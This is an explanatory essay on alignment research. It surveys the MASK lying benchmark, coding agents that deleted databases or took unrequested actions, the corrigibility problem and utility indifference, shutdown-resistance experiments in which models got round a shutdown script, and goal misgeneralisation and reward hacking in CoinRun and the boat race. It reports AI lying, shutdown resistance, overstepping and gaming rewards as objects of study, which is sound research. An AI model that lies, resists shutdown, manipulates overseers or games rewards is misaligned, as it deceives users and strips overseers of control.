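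| What happens | False statement? | Lie, for Ren and colleagues? | Deception, for Ward and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a falsehood that it believes | Yes | No | No |
| It says something false that it doesn't believe, and the user accepts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does the same, but the user sees through it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It misleads the user with a true remark | No | No | Yes |
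| It is misinformed, and what it says to mislead the user happens to be true | No | Yes | No |

A developer might well want to catch everything in the last four rows. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, adapted Ward and colleagues' definition to cover "attempting to systematically cause a false belief", so a failed lie also counts.

MASK turns the definition of lying into a measurement using 1,500 human-written examples, each about a fact with a known answer. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for publicity material. The researchers then ask about the same fact three times neutrally, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. A second language model converts all the answers into a standard form, and a simple program compares them.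 The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the known answer.

Ren and colleagues listed lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Developers have since replaced all ten, but the relation between computing power and honesty may stay relevant for longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that used accuracy as a measure of honesty would have rated the models trained with more computing power as more honest.

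Some of the second correlation may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't count as lying, and larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers could be scored as lies. A model could also get a perfect honesty score by refusing every question.

Ren and colleagues checked the measurement in two ways. On 150 examples, hand labelling agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been a lie, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

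### When a definition replaces the idea

Adam Shimi described the main danger of this technique in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (August 2021). A researcher tired of muddled arguments hurries to write down a formula and then studies it. The mathematics may be sound, but the researcher may never have checked that the formula captures the idea they wanted to understand. Shimi admitted doing this with his own definition of goal-directedness.

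He suggested imagining that the definition has already failed and looking for where it went wrong. He also recommended listing examples and counterexamples before writing any formula, and building several conflicting definitions. Elegance doesn't make up for leaving out something important. Shimi thought people trained in philosophy or the social sciences might need the opposite advice, since they may formalise too little.

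The work on side effects followed much of this advice. Krakovna and colleagues built their test worlds to make definitions fail, and they described avoiding the failures they had found as "a bare minimum". But each of their definitions uses changes in what the agent could do as a stand-in for harm to people. Suppose a robot opens a private letter, reads it and puts it back. This barely changes what the robot can achieve, so the penalty is close to zero, but the owner would object. Improving the baseline would not fix this, because the penalty would still measure changes in the robot's abilities, while the owner suffers the loss.

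In MASK, Ren and colleagues define lying partly by intent, but they don't check for intent. Instead, they choose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, and treat that as enough.

This is reasonable when a model deceives the user it is talking to. But *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK, including one that asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and another that asks it to write disinformation. A user who asks for disinformation knows that it is false, so the model is helping that user deceive somebody else. This may be just as harmful, but a developer would probably prevent it by training the model to refuse, which wouldn't make the model any more honest with its own users. GPT-4o's admissions don't settle the matter either, since a novelist would also agree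 that her last sentence was untrue.

MASK still measures something that accuracy tests miss, but a single lying rate is not the chance that a model will deceive the person using it.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

Side effects have become a practical problem for people who let language models operate their computers. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites reports of a coding agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in July 2025 and another that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, coding agents completed more than 95% of their tasks on average but did so safely only 37.0% of the time. The tasks are designed to expose this kind of failure, so agents probably do less damage in ordinary work.

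How clearly the user states the limits seems to matter a great deal. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the experiments in *Overeager Coding Agents* covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt included a sentence stating what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when that sentence was left out. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence instead of working out the limits from the task. That may be so, but the sentence also gives the agent information, and a new employee without it might overstep too.

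Neither these benchmarks nor *Task Success Is Not Enough* appears to measure damage with relative reachability or attainable utility. One reason is probably that nobody can calculate how reachable every possible state of a company's computers is, or how well an agent could pursue a set of arbitrary goals on them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instead relies on its lists of authorised changes, and *VeriHarm-Bench* uses programs that test for particular harms.

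Counting unauthorised changes also fits the complaint better. Renaming a colleague's files is easy to undo, so relative reachability would barely count it, but the colleague still didn't agree to it. However, this approach requires a written list for every task, which the older definitions were meant to avoid.

The older ideas are now used mainly for other purposes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty to restrain language-model agents, but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much an agent can influence its surroundings, which is related to reachability but isn't a measure of damage.

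The choice of baseline is also still a problem. A test that compares a shared folder before and after an agent's work, and flags every change not on the list, uses the starting state as its baseline. This is harmless in a simulation where only the agent acts, but in a real office a colleague may edit a file in the meantime, and the test would count that edit against the agent. An agent trained to pass such a test would have a reason to undo the colleague's edit, just as the agent in the restaurant had a reason to take away the customer's sushi.

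## The off switch and reasoning under uncertainty: listing what a solution must do

One of the small worlds in which Turner and colleagues tested their penalty contained an off switch that the agent could disable. It reflects the worry that an advanced AI system might resist shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't pursue the goal once it has stopped.

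A simple program stops when somebody presses a button, but a more capable agent might be able to disable the button, persuade people not to press it, or build other agents that have no button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned this worry into a list of requirements. They called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite its incentives to resist. They began with shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and they didn't expect anyone to use their button on a real machine.

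### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues considered agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The programmers have written one function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The programmers want to combine them into a single function, U, that meets five requirements.

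| Requirement | A bad solution that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shut down when somebody presses the button | An agent that notices the signal and carries on working |
| Have no incentive to prevent the press | An agent that would obey the button, but hides its mistakes so that nobody presses it |
| Have no incentive to cause the press | An agent that gets so much utility from shutting down that it misbehaves until somebody presses the button |
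| Build other agents only if they obey the button too | An agent that stops while the machines it built keep running |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | An agent that is safe because it never does anything |

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 proposal that gives an agent negative rewards everywhere except in a shutdown state, where the reward is zero. The agent goes straight to that state, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

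Soares and colleagues also rejected two broader ideas. One was to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. An agent with the wrong goal would still gain from misleading people, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the penalty didn't cover. They thought it a mistake to build a system that searches for such loopholes, even if the search were likely to fail.

The other idea was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would learn from people. Suppose its goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and it has to find out what satisfies them. The programmers assume they can stop it by telling it they are dissatisfied. But the agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and then resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them.

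### Making the agent indifferent

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to give a fixed amount of utility for shutting down if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on that amount. In the invented example below, normal work is worth 100. The agent can act honestly, hide a mistake, or provoke its programmers. Hiding and provoking each take time, which reduces the value of its work to 95.

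| Utility for shutting down | Act honestly (50% chance of a press) | Hide a mistake (10%) | Provoke the programmers (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | **86.5** | 18.5 |
| 500 | 300 | 135.5 | **459.5** |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |

An agent that gets too little utility from shutting down hides its mistake, while one that gets too much provokes someone into pressing the off switch. Soares and colleagues proved that thresholds of this kind exist whenever such manipulations are available. At exactly 100, the agent gains nothing from either manipulation, but the right amount won't stay at 100. If the agent won a lottery and could suddenly achieve far more, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

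*Utility indifference* keeps adjusting the amount. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI system guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. A clever system would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened. In the version that Soares and colleagues tested, the agent takes a first action a₁, observes o, which tells it whether somebody has pressed the button, and takes a final action a₂. Its utility is

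$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses,}\end{cases}$$

where

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The adjustment f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is therefore the same whether or not somebody presses the button. Since f doesn't depend on the final action, the agent still shuts down when it receives the signal. It also won't sacrifice any of its work just to change the chance of a press.

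This fails when the agent builds something. Suppose it is writing the software for some cranes, and making them obey the shutdown button takes 1 unit of work. U_S assigns a utility of −1,000 to cranes that ignore the button.

| | Cranes that obey the button | Cranes that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
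| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds cranes that ignore the button. Even a penalty of a million wouldn't change this, because f adds back whatever U_S subtracts. The agent won't give up even a little work to keep its creations under control.

The construction also fails two requirements that it seemed designed to meet. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility *given no press* is 10. Since f gives the agent the same amount if the button is pressed, the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent acts as though arranging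 to shut down after tails would prevent tails.

By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. It therefore has incentives both to cause and to prevent a press. An agent that couldn't reach its button might even commit itself to do something destructive whenever events turned out worse than it expected, so that somebody else would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about consequences might solve the coin problem. The cranes seemed harder, because the refund that causes the problem is central to the method. The cranes example also showed a tension between requirements on the list. An agent that does its normal work exactly as if there were no button won't use any resources to keep the button working. Somebody has to decide how much of that work the agent should sacrifice for this. The answer can't be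 "as much as it takes", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Thornley's theorems

These results might have been peculiar to utility functions, so the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether the difficulty would remain under weaker assumptions. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses a shorter list of requirements: the agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley then proved three theorems about agents that meet seemingly harmless conditions.

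Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of outcomes it likes more. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers staying on, or to cause one if it prefers shutting down. To be safe, it must not prefer either.

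The next theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely manage this if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The slightest improvement to one option breaks exact indifference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers up to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short run to two in a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

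An agent might find manipulating the button too much trouble, so the last theorem concerns how much it will give up to control whether it is shut down. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover five facts today and four tomorrow than six today and two tomorrow, which takes only a little patience. Suppose it would also rather discover six and two than discover six today and then shut down. It must then prefer five and four to six and shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutting down tomorrow. Agents that prefer to be shut down would give something up to bring it about. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, and most useful work requires patience.

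So an agent that satisfies all of Thornley's conditions can't reliably meet even the shorter list. Any solution has to break at least one condition, and he considered which it could be. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless. Utility indifference breaks the condition that a preference between two options mustn't depend on what else is available, and it has the problems described above. Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its button, but Thornley doubted anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. On a first look, he found no condition where breaking it would clearly help and developers could clearly train a useful agent to do so. He went on to explore agents that break completeness.

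### Agents with incomplete preferences

Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician probably still can't decide after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they were indifferent, the £100 would settle it, so their preferences are incomplete. Thornley proposes designing agents that similarly lack a preference between any two histories that end in shutdown at different times, but have ordinary preferences between histories of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

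Thornley and colleagues respond to the worry that the agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. They argue that actions in the real world rarely fix the time of shutdown and instead change how likely each time is. For such choices, the proposal and some further conditions imply that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. One version of the resulting rule adds up how well an option does at each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. The numbers below are again invented.

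| | Leave the overseer alone | Persuade the overseer to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early / late shutdown | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% |
| Score if shutdown is early / late | 5 / 10 | 4 / 9 |
| Expected score | 6 | **8** |
| Sum that ignores the chances | **15** | 13 |

An ordinary agent persuades the overseer because the late shutdown is worth more. An agent that follows the other rule takes into account only that persuasion loses it a point, no matter when shutdown happens.

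To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues put one through the same small maze many times without letting it remember its earlier runs. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c on run i is

$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. If the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row, choosing it again multiplies the reward by about 0.59, while the short run multiplies it by about 1.69. The agent can't simply alternate, because it doesn't remember what it did last time. Thornley and colleagues proved that its best policy is to choose the length at random, with equal chances, and then collect as many coins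 as that length allows.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trained like this would behave the same way in mazes they hadn't seen. They measured "neutrality", which is 0 for an agent that always picks the same length and 1 for an even choice between two, and "usefulness", the share of the available coins an agent collects given its chosen length. Ordinary agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0 on neutrality with both algorithms, and 0.67 and 0.64 on usefulness. The specially trained agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, and 0.74 on usefulness with both. The researchers hadn't expected the gain in usefulness, and suggested that random choices had kept the agents from relying too much on the training mazes.

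They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of such mazes. On 1,000 new questions, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. When it could gain time by influencing a human overseer, it did so in 47% of cases, compared with 91% for an ordinarily trained model.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, an updated account from June 2026, tested two larger models on 500 questions in which the model could give something up to delay shutdown. Training had included no questions about changing the odds, but it still reduced the average probability that the model would make this trade, from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions on which the trade was the most likely answer fell from more than half to almost none.

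That is encouraging, but under the theory the agent will never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, and 0.30 is well above zero. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when the delay didn't lower its score, or even when it improved the score at every length. It may have learned a cruder rule than the intended one, such as not changing the time of shutdown. Choosing an answer about a hypothetical shutdown is also much easier than working for days while expecting a real one.

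### Objections to the proposal

The subagent requirement, which utility indifference failed to meet, is also a problem for this proposal. In a discussion of the June results, a defender of the proposal conceded that it gives no guarantee about subagents. The agent would build them if doing so looked worthwhile no matter when shutdown came. He gave two reasons not to worry too much: an agent that copies itself produces copies that share its neutrality, and it won't give anything up to keep its subagents hidden, so people would probably notice them. Thornley's shorter list had left out the subagent requirement.

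In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. Suppose the short run offers one coin and the long run offers a million. The neutral agent still takes the short run half the time, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because the score is based only on the coins available at the chosen length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by useful. They argue that in the wider world, neutral agents would act like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. Such a person could do a lot of good work but might not look before crossing the road. Cullen and colleagues plan to test how useful these agents are in the ordinary sense but haven't done so yet.

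Thorstad also doubts that the theorems have much bearing on catastrophes. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that it should stop, since people who urgently ask a machine to do so probably have a good reason. Thornley wants a separate safeguard because developers may fail to make agents care about what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes does the wrong thing is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of disaster.

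He also finds the experimental evidence of resistance weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the script in 88% to 95% of cases. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, this fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. This is reassuring about these models, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of agent the shutdown problem concerns, which understands the instruction and has a goal that conflicts with it.

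*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also arrives at incomplete preferences, but by a different route. It models shutdown as a game in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that people signal to it, and argues for combining incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what people want. The 2015 paper had described such uncertainty as inadequate on its own.

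### One criterion behind many requirements

The requirements on a list don't always conflict. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI used such a list to study how to reason about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. But a real reasoner may know the rules of arithmetic and still not know the trillionth digit of π, so it has to guess, and some guesses are better than others.

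*Logical Induction* (2016) listed what a good method of assigning probabilities to claims should do. A computer should be able to carry it out. Its probabilities should eventually settle down and respect the logical relations between claims. It should learn patterns, such as by giving each possible digit of π a probability of about 10% when it has no better way to predict the digit. It shouldn't become certain of a claim that can be neither proved nor refuted.

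Garrabrant and colleagues treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices instead of building a method for each requirement. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if false. Each day the reasoner sets prices, a theorem prover publishes more results, and traders buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

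Several of the requirements follow from this criterion, because a reasoner that broke them would give some simple trader an unlimited profit:

- Suppose the price of a claim swings between 0.40 and 0.60 for ever. A trader who buys one share at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 makes 0.20 each time, and never has more than 0.40 at risk. The price must therefore settle down.
- Suppose the theorem prover has shown that A implies B, but A costs 0.70 and B costs 0.50. A trader can sell A, buy B and keep the 0.20, since B pays out whenever A does. A reasoner that went on making such mistakes would lose without limit.
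- Suppose the price of a claim that nobody can refute falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 0.50, another at 0.25, another at 0.125, and so on. It never spends more than 1 in total, but its number of shares has no limit, and the claim could still be true. The price must therefore stay above some positive number.

Even a criterion this strong can be met. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, states the main theorem that for any such theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. The paper still calls the result a "partial solution".

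Two of the unmet requirements are practical. The known algorithm is far too slow to use because it has to track a growing number of traders, and its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear. It also can't prioritize the claims that matter for a decision. A third requirement, from the logician Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner should approach certainty in a true general claim as it checks more and more of the claim's cases. This conflicts with the rule against becoming certain of what can't be proved, because some true general claims have no proof from the reasoner's axioms.

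### What is missing from the list

For both problems, researchers could use the list to reject a candidate quickly. Five lines were enough to show what was wrong with utility indifference, and each failure needed only one example. A candidate that passes every test is harder to judge, because the list may be missing a requirement or include one it shouldn't.

Thorstad, for example, drops the rule against causing shutdown, which both Soares and Thornley had included in their lists. He sees no reason why an agent that realises its own actions are about to lead to catastrophe shouldn't encourage people to switch it off. This objection is reasonable, and it could not have come from a theorem about those lists.

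The 2015 list also does not define shutting down, so an agent could meet all five requirements and still shut down in a way that hurts people. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent in the middle of a construction project might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once. If it first had to dismantle whatever was unsafe, parts of it would need to keep running for hours or days after somebody pressed the button.

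## Goals learned by accident: finding the simplest setting where the worry appears

Work on the off switch assumes that an agent has some goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked where that goal comes from. Developers write the reward function, not the model's goal, and several goals may produce the same high-scoring behaviour. A system with the wrong goal could therefore do well throughout training, and nobody would notice until its circumstances changed.

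They gave the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. In the training mazes every door is red and nothing else is, so the agent might learn to go to doors or to go to red things. If a new maze has blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things would head for those objects as skilfully as it used to find doors. This differs from reward hacking because the reward function was correct.

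Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with *mesa-optimisers*, trained models that themselves search through possible plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. This worry was close to untestable in 2019, because they expected mesa-optimisers mostly in systems more advanced than any that existed, and researchers had no precise general definition of an optimiser to check a neural network against. They offered theoretical arguments and left experiments for later.

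### What the experiment needs

The door example already contains most of what an experiment needs. The reward has to be correct, because a bad reward would explain the failure. Two goals have to earn about the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour in the test. The agent must also stay skilful during the test, or its behaviour won't reveal what it is trying to do.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a formal version of the requirement that two goals look alike in training. Write Π\*(U, σ) for the set of policies that are best for goal U under training conditions σ. Training is ambiguous between U and another goal Ũ if

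$$\Pi^*(U,\sigma)=\Pi^*(\tilde U,\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\text{ used in training.}$$

In the red-door mazes, the best route to a door is also the best route to something red. More training on the same mazes would make the agent better at finding that route, but wouldn't teach it which goal the developers meant.

The experiment can leave out language, people and any attempt to deceive the developers. It can even leave out the internal search, because an experimenter can study the objective a system appears to pursue just by watching it. Hubinger and colleagues called this the *behavioural objective* and distinguished it from the objective that a mesa-optimiser uses internally.

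### A reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced nine tiny worlds, including the one with the box in the corner. Each is at most ten cells by ten, and the agent can only move up, down, left or right. The agent sees a reward, while the experimenters also keep a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what they wanted.

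In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a small track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point for every step. An agent that backs off an arrow tile and moves onto it again earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Repeating this for the full 100 steps earns about 50 points, as much as the agent could earn by sailing round the track. The hidden score, which counts clockwise progress, stays near zero.

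Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because training was unstable. Both types of agent learned to collect the reward by going back and forth.

Leike and colleagues deliberately judged the agent by a score it never sees. One can object that this is unfair, but they wanted agents that follow the spirit of an instruction, because real reward functions will contain mistakes too. The boat race still can't test the worry about learned goals, because its reward is wrong.

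Their lava world has a correct reward. The agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, but the Rainbow and A2C agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Getting stuck against a wall is a failure, but it doesn't show that the agent has a different goal.

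### Moving the coin

The setting that separated the two came from CoinRun, a video game designed for another purpose. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen. A character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The game can generate any number of levels, but the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right.

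Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

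The agent might have run past the coin because it had learned to go right, or because it had learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. So the researchers also tried levels where the agent could walk through the end wall.

| What the agent may have learned | Coin at the end | Coin moved | End wall it can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Reaches the end | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
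| Go right | Reaches the end | Runs on to the end | Walks through |
| Go to the end wall | Reaches the end | Runs on to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Moves that work only in familiar levels | Reaches the end | Dies or gets stuck | Dies or gets stuck |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "go right".

The training algorithm also has a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, the part that chose the moves had learned to go right, and neither had learned that the coin mattered.

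The researchers then varied the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of them made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over just the rightmost 20% of the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and correcting this mouse took more variety. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the mouse still relied on going to the corner, though that no longer worked perfectly. It stopped only when the region was quite large.

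In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had never distinguished between colour and shape, so the choice wasn't a mistake by that standard.

### Was the agent merely incompetent?

An agent that can't play the new levels will also miss the coin, so Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes separately. They recorded a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end but missed the coin. They took the capability figures from the training levels, but an agent also has to get past the obstacles to reach the end of a test level.

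Counting coins alone would have been misleading, because an agent running to the right will bump into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinarily trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers watched the trained agent, they saw it run past coins. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin a little less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

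Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a failing agent is pursuing something. Let τ be the path the agent takes. They compare how probable τ would be for an agent with some goal R and for a "device" d that follows fixed responses to what is in front of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights η are how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if its reward is low but, on average, its paths are more probable for an agent than for a device. The researchers tried this definition on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a more probable path.

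| Path | −log p for an agent | −log p for a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders about when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The test classified all of these correctly, but the sums over goals and devices quickly become too large to compute, so the researchers didn't apply it to CoinRun.

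Scoring the agent on the suspected goal is easier. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for a mouse that should find cheese but may have learned to go to a corner. The researchers also scored the mouse on reaching the corner, but never used that score in training. They tested it in mazes where the two goals agree as well. The results suggested that mice who did badly at finding cheese could still navigate well enough to reach the corner.

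### Do toy results carry over?

CoinRun is one clear example, which is enough to show that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee the intended goal. It can't show how often large models learn the wrong goal. It also doesn't establish whether the agent searches through plans internally, and Langosco and colleagues stated that they had not demonstrated mesa-optimisation.

Varying the coin's position fixed the problem in the game, but this remedy probably carries over to chatbots less well than the failure does. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the position because they had built the problem around it. A chatbot's developers don't have a list of everything that happened to accompany good behaviour in its training.

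Language models have since played the boat race too. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the prompt gave them a text picture of the grid and the possible moves but did not state a goal. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden score of 48.42, close to the maximum. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.06, which rose to 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps.

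The researchers then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. Before training, all of them scored near the bottom on both measures. With training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, although the larger one hadn't finished training. So the loop from 2017 reappeared in language models trained on the same faulty reward. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking seems to have guessed what the designers wanted, which the 2017 agents couldn't do.

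Results from full-sized language models may not carry over to other models either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models further on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts. This didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the flaws as educational. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, and another study that found it in well under 1% of answers.

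### Alice and Bob

The CoinRun agent was trained from scratch, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with many behaviours already learned from text. It may also be able to distinguish training tasks from real ones. Reinforcement learning could then change which behaviour the model shows without teaching it anything new.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a minimal setting for this possibility. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a label, A or B, which had nothing to do with its content. The researchers wrote example answers for two characters:

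| | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

They trained the model to imitate 1,500 of these answers, each beginning with the character's name. The model then answered as Alice and as Bob about equally often. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers, regardless of the name given.

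The model acted as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The same questions appeared under both labels, so the model was refusing questions it could answer under the other label. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model acted as Bob and refused questions labelled A.

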